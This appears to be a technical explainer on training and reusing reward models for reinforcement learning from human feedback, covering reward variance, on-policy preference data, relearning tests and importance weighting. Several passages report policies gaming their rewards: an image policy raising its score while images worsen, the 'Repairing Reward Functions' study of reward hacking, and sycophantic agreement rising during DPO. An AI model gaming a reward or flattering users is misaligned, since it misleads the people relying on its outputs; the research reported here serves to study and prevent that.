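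In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's responses, so *on-policy accuracy* is the relevant measure, at least at the start. Public benchmarks measure *off-policy accuracy*, on responses from other models. Choosing among the five trained models by UltraFeedback accuracy would have selected the one trained without on-policy pairs, which was the worst at ranking the policy's responses.

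After one epoch of training, which covered half of the prompts, the purely off-policy model had also raised the true reward least, and the model trained on the half-and-half mixture had raised it most. Razin and colleagues plotted the true reward without giving figures, but only one ordering of the six reward models fits the rank correlations they published. The last column of the table gives that ordering.

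The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with a policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, with another gold model and with another way of normalising scores. In the same reconstruction, the reward model trained only on off-policy pairs ranked last in all four repeats. The model trained on 75% on-policy pairs ranked first in three of them, and the model trained on 100% on-policy pairs ranked first in the other. These rankings don't show the size of the gaps, some of which may be within the noise of three runs per reward model.

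Over longer training, the true reward levelled off earlier when the policy was trained on the learned models than when it was trained on the gold reward, and in some cases it fell. Razin and colleagues saw this particularly with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's responses. In the first couple of epochs, however, one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than the gold reward it approximated, even though it was wrong about a third of the time on the policy's responses.

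### Why narrowly spread scores slow training

Razin and colleagues attribute this to reward variance. To put the reward models on a common scale, they sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each model's 5,000 scores to have a standard deviation of 1. The reward variance in the table is therefore the share of a model's total variance that lies among responses to the same prompt. With no on-policy pairs, that share was about 31%. The rest was variance between prompts, which doesn't help the policy because it doesn't choose its prompts.

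Two invented reward models show the difference. Each scores three summaries of two Reddit posts, and the policy writes the three summaries of a post with equal probability. The first model spreads its scores within each post:

| Wide scores | Best summary | Middle summary | Worst summary | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.96 |
| Post 2 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.96 |

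The second spends nearly all of its spread on the difference between the posts:

| Narrow scores | Best summary | Middle summary | Worst summary | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| Post 2 | −0.88 | −0.98 | −1.08 | 0.007 |

Both models rank the summaries of each post perfectly, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.98 in both. Best-of-N sampling would pick the same summaries with either model, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method. Policy gradient uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. The best summary of post 1 scores 1.20 above average in the wide table and 0.10 above average in the narrow one, so the narrow scores push its probability up one-twelfth as strongly. Without a KL penalty, exact gradient steps on the narrow scores would take the policy along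 the same path at one-twelfth the speed. With a penalty weight β of 1, the final policies would also differ. The best summary would become 11 times as likely as the worst under the wide scores, but only 1.2 times as likely under the narrow ones.

The general argument is easiest for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every response. Let V be the average score for a prompt. The gradient of V with respect to the logit of response *y* is

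π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − V ).

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squares of these terms, Σ π² (r − V)². Probabilities are at most 1, so π² is at most π, and the sum is at most Σ π (r − V)², which is the reward variance. The gradient's length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward. If all the likely responses score about the same, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy.

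A flat starting point alone would not prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. Their first theorem covers language models in general and states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

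C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. The constant C depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's weights affect its outputs. The bound holds for gains in either the reward model's score or the true reward. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2.

An exponent of −1/3 is a weak dependence. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight only doubles the minimum time, and the drop from 0.630 to 0.314 in the mixing experiment raises it by just 26%. The constant also shrinks with the square of the response length, so the theorem doesn't give a realistic training time for responses of several hundred tokens. It shows that a very small variance must make training slow, but not that a larger one makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction,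 proving that the expected improvement from a basic policy gradient method is at least proportional to the reward variance. This improvement is in the score that the policy trains on, and the true reward may not improve with it.

The second theorem concerns accuracy. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models:

1. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly, but all of its scores lie within 1/T of each other. Its reward variance is at most 1/T², so the time to reach a given gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to T. Since T can be any number, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.
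2. The second gives a score of 1 to one good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. It gets right only the pairs that include the good response. With 1,000 possible responses, that is 0.2% of pairs. The time it needs is at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of the good response.

The second reward model works because it correctly scores the one response that training will make dominant. The example is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. The fuller version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. A developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind they have. The same construction shows why a reward model that suits one policy may fail with another, since the variance depends on which responses the policy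 is likely to produce.

### How strong is the evidence for reward variance?

In the mixing experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. These figures are only weak evidence that variance matters and accuracy doesn't, because they come from six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be perfectly accurate and have low variance. The rank correlation for variance was 0.71, which six items in random order would match or exceed about 7% of the time.

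The flattened reward is also the only reward model that separates the two explanations. Across the five trained models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rose together, with a correlation of 0.999. Without the flattened reward, the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and the gain in the training score would rise from 0.14 to 1, the same as for variance. The on-policy pairs may have helped because they spread the scores further apart, because they made the rankings more accurate, or both.

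How the researchers flattened the reward also matters. The flattened reward has almost no variance on half of the prompts, so an average of 0.111 means about 0.22 on the other half, close to the gold reward's 0.256. Training on it is therefore much like training on the gold reward with half of the prompts removed, so it is unsurprising that training was slower. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other percentages and scaling factors, but the test still provides little evidence about a reward model whose scores fall in a moderately narrow range on every prompt.

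In the four repeats, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was between 0.26 and 0.41, while its correlation with the gain in the score used for training was between 0.66 and 0.94. The correlation with true reward is lower, as the theory would predict, because variance determines how fast the policy raises the reward model's score, but whether this helps depends on the reward model's accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward than variance alone did in every repeat, though in one the difference was only 0.29 against 0.26.

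A reward model with high reward variance can produce a smaller gain in true reward than one with low variance. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy against four public reward models. The model with the highest variance (0.549) had an on-policy accuracy of 63.9%. It produced the largest gain in its own score (0.474) but the smallest gain in true reward (0.108). The model with the lowest variance (0.405) had an on-policy accuracy of 70.0% and produced the largest gain in true reward (0.176).

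Multiplying a narrow reward model's scores doesn't fix it either. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the trends. Multiplication magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels most of a uniform change in scale.

GRPO's rescaling within each prompt enlarges small differences in reward, along with any noise in them, so the spread is only useful if it reflects real differences in quality. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes image reward models that give nearly identical scores to all images for one prompt. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned these meaningless differences into large updates, and the policy learned to raise the score while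 the images got worse.

Adding random noise to the rewards also raises their measured variance. *ReDit* (2025) did this, citing the theorems of Razin and colleagues, and reported faster and better training. But noise that is independent of the response averages out of the expected policy gradient, so it can't make a flat objective steeper. If the method works, it must be for another reason, perhaps because the noise adds exploration or breaks ties that would otherwise leave GRPO with no update. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of language models, took the simpler approach of dropping any prompt whose rollouts all received the same reward and sampling others to fill the batch.

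### What mixtures gain in open training recipes

Most other comparisons of preference data use DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so they show which pairs produce a better policy. The same pairs may also produce a better reward model, since DPO's implicit reward is trained with the same kind of loss, but these comparisons don't test that.

The best controlled of these comparisons also favours a mixture. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the algorithm and the number of pairs fixed and changed only the source of the responses. The table gives its results with UltraFeedback prompts, as win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a chatbot benchmark that corrects for response length.

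| Pairs used for DPO | Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

*SIMPLEMIX* found that neither on-policy nor off-policy data was clearly better by itself, and that an equal mix of the two beat every other ratio tested. The paper's headline gain, an average of 6.03 points over a single source, matches only the Tülu model's results. For the Llama model, the average gain across both datasets was 3.0 points.

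The two sources tied overall but did better on different tasks. For the Llama model, on-policy pairs were 5.7 points better on mathematics and 7.0 points better on coding, while off-policy pairs were about 3 points better on creative writing and personal recommendations. A plausible reason is that the public responses come from many models and show more ways of answering an open question. When Li and Khashabi got more variety from the policy itself, by raising the sampling temperature or prompting for different answers, both quality and the win rate fell. Keeping only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs improved the mixture further.

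A single pair can also mix a response from the policy with one from another model. *AIR* (2025) paired one response from the policy with each of four responses from other models. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56, with the score gaps between the two responses matched across the strategies. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls a pair on-policy if just one of its responses comes from the starting policy, and found that including such pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses. By that definition, 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model, or about 7%, were on-policy. That share is not directly comparable to the 50% in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where both responses came from the policy.

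The best share of on-policy data probably depends on how good the policy already is. A weak policy seems to benefit from seeing responses it couldn't write, and a stronger one from learning to choose among its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a weak 7-billion-parameter model did much better when trained on pairs from a 72-billion-parameter model than on its own pairs. On-policy pairs were better for models that were already instruction-tuned. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) ran two rounds of training. The better source for the first round differed from model to model, but after a first round on off-policy pairs, on-policy pairs worked better in the second.

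*CroCo* (2026), which trained models in several languages, makes a stronger case for on-policy pairs. A 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own responses. The same procedure with another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses, not their quality, but the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so this test can't fully separate source from quality.

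Some successful recipes use no on-policy pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on pairs of responses from 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models raised the Tülu 3 8B model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The original preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0. *Olmo 3* used the same method to build 200,000 pairs for its reasoning models, always treating a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses alone made Olmo worse, but training on the pairs improved it. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark, although it lost two points on a mathematics benchmark.

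The approach is less dependable than these results suggest. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried various generator pairs on several models, and the average result ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.8. Using the approach to train a reward model carries a further risk. If the winner always comes from the larger model, a reward model can label the pairs correctly by recognising that model's style. That style hardly varies among one policy's responses, so the reward model could be very accurate on its training pairs and still give the policy's rollouts nearly equal scores. DPO doesn't face this problem in the same form because it doesn't score new rollouts.

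Direct evidence on reward models is scarcer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt, paired the best with a random one, and varied how often responses of different quality appeared. Removing some of the middling responses tended to raise the reward model's test accuracy, while removing low-scoring ones lowered it. In the test pairs, rejected responses scored about 15 on average and chosen ones about 25, so a training set without poor responses would not have covered the quality range of the rejected half. The same reasoning applies to a policy, because its own samples cover the range it writes in now, while responses from better models cover the range that training is supposed to reach.

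The source of the preference data can also pass on habits that nobody was labelling. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model went along with users' assertions. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. Average benchmark scores, which most of these comparisons use to choose between data sources, would not have revealed the difference.

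## Reusing a reward model with a different policy

Preference labels are expensive, so a team with a working reward model has good reason to reuse it for the next version of its policy, for a larger model, or with another training algorithm. Other teams may download it to train their own policies. The reward model then has to score responses from a policy that supplied none of its training data.

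Success with the original policy is weak evidence that a reward model will work with a different policy. *Relearning* is a more direct test, in which researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and measure that policy's true reward. The result matters to a team that plans to reuse the reward, but a team that needs only the original policy can discard the reward and ignore the result.

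### Relearning in simulated control tasks

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of relearning, used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalised slightly for effort. The study alternated between training a policy and comparing short stretches of its behaviour, collecting 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. A program labelled each comparison by picking one stretch as better, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the stretches' true rewards.

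The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Total training ranged from 1 million time steps (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round). At each setting, they ran the whole procedure ten times and then trained five fresh policies on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 fresh policies per setting.

More training between rounds raised the original policy's true reward but lowered the true reward of fresh policies. A developer who judged the reward models by the policies trained alongside them would have picked the reward models that worked worst for fresh policies.

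McKinney and colleagues suspect that the preference data was concentrated on high-reward behaviour. With 160,000 steps per round, the robot soon runs well, so most later comparisons are between two good runs. In a dataset from one of the 8-million-step training runs, the compared stretches clustered at high true reward, while those in a 1-million-step dataset were spread much more evenly from poor to good. A reward model fitted to the concentrated data gets little information about the change from flailing to running. The original policy went through that change under earlier versions of the reward model, but a fresh policy has to go through it with only the final version. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by adding poor runs back into the data.

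In the earlier worked example, a straight-line reward model works when it is refitted at every step, but no single line works on its own. The refitted line led the policy from m = 0 to the best value, m = 1. The line fitted at m = 1 is flat, however, so a new policy that starts at m = 0 and trains on it learns nothing. Keeping the old data doesn't help, because a line fitted to responses gathered evenly from m = 0 to m = 1 has a slope of 1 and keeps pushing a new policy past the optimum. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the true reward is nearly linear in the reward model's inputs, so a wrong functional form is an unlikely cause of failure and missing data is a more likely one.

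### Ensembles, and a task where the effect did not appear

McKinney and colleagues found that ensembles, best known for limiting over-optimisation, can also help a reward transfer. They built a 20-by-20 gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the true reward favours staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a network's scores for it were largely arbitrary.

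When the reward model was a single network, some fresh policies did much better than the original policy, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

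Averaging networks helps because one badly overrated cell is enough to attract a policy. If the errors in about 200 outer cells were independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five independent networks would reduce it to 1.2. Real ensembles gain less because their members learn from overlapping data and share some errors.

The crowding effect did not appear in a smaller gridworld of 10 by 10 cells. There, extra training of the original policy did not significantly harm the fresh policies, which did slightly better than the originals. Yet the learned reward still moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original policy either finds the best behaviour in every round or fails to explore at all, so there is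 little chance for gradual damage.

The way the fresh policies were trained may also matter. In the gridworlds, the best policy for the frozen reward was computed directly, with no trial and error. This tests whether the right behaviour scores highest under the reward, but not whether an untrained policy can learn that behaviour from it, which is what is suspected to have failed in HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah experiments also used a single network throughout, so they provide no evidence on whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures.

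These tasks and their true rewards are simple, but learned rewards have also failed this test in more complex tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues froze rewards learned for Atari games and trained new agents on them. As McKinney and colleagues describe it, a frozen reward could fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the original agent had behaved well. The Atari paper spends half a page on the test and does not examine what made failures more or less likely, so it is unclear whether crowded data caused them.

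### Repaired rewards under retraining

A more encouraging result comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They did not learn a reward from nothing. They started from a hand-written reward that policies were known to exploit, and learned a correction to add to it. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
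2. Compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, using simulated labels.
3. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far. The loss discourages changes where the hand-written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where it ranked a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds did reliably well. Training policies for longer than during the repair maintained or improved performance in a traffic task and a pandemic-policy task, but eventually worsened it in a task that involved dosing insulin for simulated patients.

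The contrast with HalfCheetah may come from whether the policy was restarted between rounds. The HalfCheetah policy carried over from one round to the next, so no version of the reward had to train a policy from the start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restarted the policy every round, from the reference policy's weights in all three of these tasks. Each round was therefore a relearning test, and any bad behaviour from a reward that failed it went into the next batch of comparisons.

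The insulin result is consistent with this account. Every round trained the policy for a fixed 150 iterations, so the labeller never saw behaviour that emerges only after longer training. The method also assumes that the hand-written reward errs by being too high. This is false only for the insulin task, where the reward penalises good care for the cost of the insulin. Both explanations are conjectures, but a reward can work when new policies are trained on it from new seeds and still fail when a policy trains on it for longer.

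### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

Teams looking for a ready-made language reward model usually start with a public leaderboard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new benchmark and tests whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

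Benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, used each of 113 reward models to select one, and graded the selected responses on seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average grade was 0.87. The conditions favoured a high correlation, however. They also tried stronger policies, but the choice of reward model made less difference there because all the samples were correct for so many questions.

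The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with the policy's training prompts in their data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
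| The same, but with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

PPO results levelled off among the nine well-matched reward models. Their benchmark scores span 19 points, but their PPO results span only 1.2. Within this group, the benchmark score correlates at 0.72 with the best-of-16 result and at −0.26 with the PPO result. The −0.26 is not distinguishable from zero, given only nine models and such a narrow range.

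The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy when used for PPO. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5, the worst PPO result among the 14 reward models with unflipped labels. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a Tülu-based model with a benchmark score of 55.6. Across the 14 models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72.

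Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to change the PPO results. On the same preference data, the Llama-based reward model produced a PPO result of 56.4, while the Tülu-based ones produced 59.5 to 60.7. The gap remained when the researchers reran the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty.

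Malik and colleagues also blame mismatched prompts for the weaker results of the two Tülu-based models trained on other data. But those two were trained on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, while the Tülu collection is more than three times as large and includes some responses from the policy itself. The weaker results could therefore come from the prompts, the responses or the amount of data.

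All of these PPO figures are for the best checkpoint of each run. A team that could not measure true quality during training would not know which checkpoint to keep, so a mismatched reward model could do worse in practice than in the table.

### Why best-of-N sampling is more forgiving

Best-of-16 sampled its responses from the same Tülu policy that PPO started from. The Llama-based reward models chose well among that policy's responses, at least on the test questions, but PPO training with them failed. Poor ranking at the start of training is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, and the differences between the two methods are more likely to.

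Best-of-16 cannot move far from the policy. Its KL divergence from the policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats for N = 16, and no response becomes more than 16 times as likely as before. If the policy writes a badly overrated response once in 10,000 samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000. A bound that Tang and colleagues proved also limits the effect of reward errors. Its first factor, √(1 + χ²), is at most N/√(2N − 1), or 2.9 for N = 16, so the average error on the selected responses is at most 2.9 times the root mean squared error on the policy's ordinary responses.

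PPO has no comparable cap. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^20, or about 485 million, for every point by which its score is higher. Real runs stop long before reaching that solution, but the policy still changes with every update, and the reward model has to score responses that the starting policy would hardly ever have written, whereas in best-of-16 it scores only the starting policy's responses.

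The Llama-based reward models may have ranked Tülu's responses well but given them scores that were too close together, which slows PPO but does not affect best-of-N sampling. They may instead have become less accurate as the policy changed during training. The published results are not enough to tell which happened.

A third possible explanation is that reward models favor text that resembles the output of their base model. On 977 prompts with responses from eight models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank their own base model's output somewhat higher than other reward models do, regardless of the preference data used to train them. A Llama-based reward model could therefore reward a Tülu policy for sounding more like Llama. However, the bias is small, and nobody has shown that it can account for a loss of three to six points.

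### Shared lineage and on-policy data

Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on policy" if it descends from the same model as the policy. The term refers to the reward model's starting weights, or *lineage*, regardless of who wrote the responses in its preference pairs. For example, a Tülu-based reward model trained on the Skywork pairs shares the policy's lineage, but none of those pairs were collected from the policy to train it. A Llama-based reward model trained on the Tülu collection has a different lineage, though some of its pairs contain the policy's responses.

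A reward model's lineage and the source of its preference pairs each seem to matter when the other stays fixed. Malik and colleagues changed the lineage but kept the preference data the same, and the PPO result fell. In the mixing experiment by Razin and colleagues, every reward model started from the policy's own fine-tuned weights and only the source of the pairs changed. Accuracy on the policy's responses rose with the share of on-policy pairs. Neither experiment varied both factors, so it remains open whether enough on-policy pairs could make up for using a different base model from the policy's.

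Malik and colleagues advise teams to train a reward model on their own base model with a leading reward model's published preference data and settings, rather than reuse the leading model itself. This requires a training run but no new labels. The reward model and the policy then share a base model, but the preference pairs are still off-policy.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) give partial counter-evidence on how well benchmarks predict PPO results. They collected 2,830 questions, each with two responses of similar general quality, only one of which meets the particular user's wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and again by how well each one worked with a small Qwen policy in PPO and in best-of-16 sampling. The benchmark ranking had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results and 0.26 with the best-of-16 results, so here it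 predicted PPO slightly better.

Both correlations are weak, and randomly ordering six models would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust because each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand questions, but more questions do not make up for having only six reward models. None of the six shares a lineage with the Qwen policy, so the study compares mismatched reward models only with one another and cannot show how much a mismatch hurts performance.

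### The best reward model depends on the policy

A team can look up a reward model's lineage and data. Razin and colleagues proved that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy, even among policies of equal quality. In a simplified version of their construction, a prompt has two good responses, A and B. One reward model scores A at 1 and every other response at −1, and the other does the same for B. Policy 1 writes A 20% of the time and B once in 10,000 samples, and policy 2 has these probabilities reversed.

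| Reward variance | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that favours A | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| Reward model that favours B | 0.0004 | 0.64 |

For policy 1, the reward model that favours A raises A's logit 1,600 times as fast as the one that favours B raises B's. For policy 2, the reverse is true. The theorem covers the case where the rare response is even rarer, with a probability of at most 1/T². The time to reach a given gain in true reward then grows at least in proportion to T under the badly suited reward model, but stays below a fixed limit under the well-suited one. The two reward models are equally accurate over all pairs of responses, so they would score the same on an accuracy benchmark.

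Like the other theorems in that work, this one describes an extreme case with a separate logit for every response. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Razin and colleagues trained six small policies against four public reward models and measured the gain according to a gold reward model. Each figure below is an average of three runs. The numbers in brackets are scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

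| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

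Each of the three 1-billion-parameter policies did best with a different reward model, while the three larger policies all did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Some margins are too small to mean much. The top reward models for Pythia-1B differ by 0.003, and all four results for the larger Instruct policy fall within the variation between runs. Part of the ranking also depends on the algorithm, since RM-Tulu-V2-8B led for Llama-3.2-1B with RLOO but not with GRPO.

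RewardBench scores were of some use in choosing a reward model here. The highest-scoring one was the best choice for four of the six policies, and choosing it for the other two lost 13% and 16% of the best available gain. These losses are much smaller than the one Malik and colleagues found, perhaps because these four reward models were less clearly divided into matched and mismatched ones.

### Testing a reward model before reuse

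A sensible routine starts with the cheap tests and moves on to a full training run only if the reward model passes them.

The usual first check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses. The team samples pairs of responses from the policy, using the prompts it will train on, and has people or a trusted judge label them. With 500 independent pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. That is enough to detect a reward model that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two decent ones. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,200 pairs.

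This check covers only the policy before training. The Llama-based models in the RewardBench 2 experiments would probably have passed it, since they chose well among the starting policy's responses. A sample of this size also misses rare errors. A useful extension is to draw 16 responses per prompt and label whether the highest-scoring one is better than a random one, because training will first move the policy towards responses like the highest-scoring ones.

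Measuring reward variance requires no labels, only the reward model's scores for several responses per prompt, rescaled as in the mixing experiment. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had a reward variance of 0.56 for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B but 0.32 for the Instruct version, so a value measured on one policy does not carry over to another. There is no established threshold, and reward variance is most useful for comparing candidate reward models on the same prompts. It also depends on the mix of prompts. Adding prompts whose responses always score low widens the overall spread of scores and reduces the rescaled variance, even though the policy has just as much to learn on the other prompts.

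High reward variance does not guarantee that a reward model is a good choice. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies but was not the best choice for any of them.

A short pilot run tests accuracy and variance together, along with the optimiser and the KL penalty. The team trains the policy briefly, then has people or a separate judge compare its new responses with its old ones. The reward model's own score is no substitute for this comparison. For every policy in the table, training against RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score more than training against any other reward model raised that model's score. A pilot would probably have revealed the problem with the Llama-based models, whose best checkpoints were little better than the starting policy. It would miss errors that appear late, as in the insulin task, where performance fell only after longer training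 than the repair had used.

The most demanding test is relearning from several seeds, with training at least as long as the final run. A few seeds can miss an occasional failure. If a reward ruins one training run in five, five seeds will all succeed about a third of the time, and it takes 14 seeds to bring that chance below 5%. The result applies only to the frozen reward that was tested. In the two-room gridworld, repeating the reward learning produced some rewards that worked and others that failed badly, so a team that refits its reward model has to test it again. Even when all the seeds agree, every run may exploit the same flaw, so the team still has to judge the resulting policies by something other than the learned reward.

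Repeated runs take less compute on a smaller language model from the same family, but the results may not show which reward model is best for the larger one. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came third of four for Pythia-1B, clearly behind the top two, but was clearly the best for Pythia-2.8B, so a team that had tested only on the smaller model would have rejected the best reward model for the larger one.

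## Generating samples for the policy update: variance and stability

Even if a frozen reward model scores every rollout correctly, rollouts from an older policy can push the policy update in the wrong direction or make it so noisy that training collapses.

### Why stale rollouts bias the update

The policy gradient is an average over responses drawn from the current policy, π. If an older policy, μ, wrote the responses and the training code doesn't correct for the difference, the average weights each response by how often μ would write it. Suppose a summariser wrote very short summaries 10% of the time when it generated the rollouts, and now writes them 50% of the time. The stale batch contains a fifth as many short summaries as it should. Sampling more rollouts from μ would reduce the variance of the estimate but leave this bias in place.

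With stale samples, the baseline can also change the expected update. It has no effect on the expected update when samples come from the current policy π, because ∇ log π then averages to zero. The average is generally nonzero when samples come from an older policy μ. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, the average for response *y* is μ(y) − π(y). Scores that all lie above the baseline therefore pull the policy back towards μ, and scores that all lie below it push the policy further away, regardless of the quality of the responses. GRPO and RLOO largely avoid this by computing the baseline from the same stale group, but PPO's separate value network can leave the scores offset from the baseline.

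### Importance weights over long responses

Importance weights, w = π(y|x) / μ(y|x), remove this bias at the price of variance. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the weight is a product too:

w(y) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T, where rₜ is the probability of token *t* under π divided by its probability under μ, given the tokens before it.

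Small differences in token probabilities compound in a sample's importance weight. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the old one did, the weight is 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², to measure how much noise unequal weights add to the update. It equals the number of responses in the batch when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when a single response dominates. As long as the weights and the gradients are not strongly correlated, the weighted update is about as noisy as one from a fresh batch of that size.

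Suppose each response has 1,000 tokens and the logarithm of each rₜ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The mean must be −s²/2 for the weights to average 1. The logarithm of *w* is then normal with variance 1,000s², and the average of w² is e^(1,000s²). In a large batch, the effective sample size is therefore the number of responses multiplied by e^(−1,000s²).

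| Standard deviation per token | KL divergence between old and current policy | Median weight | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 nats | 0.82 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 1.25 nats | 0.29 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5 nats | 0.007 | 0.005% |

In the last row, matching one fresh response takes about 22,000 stale ones. Response length matters as much as the size of the shift. At a shift of 0.02 per token, 10,000-token responses leave an effective share of only 1.8%, while a 40-token Reddit summary keeps 67% even at a shift of 0.1.

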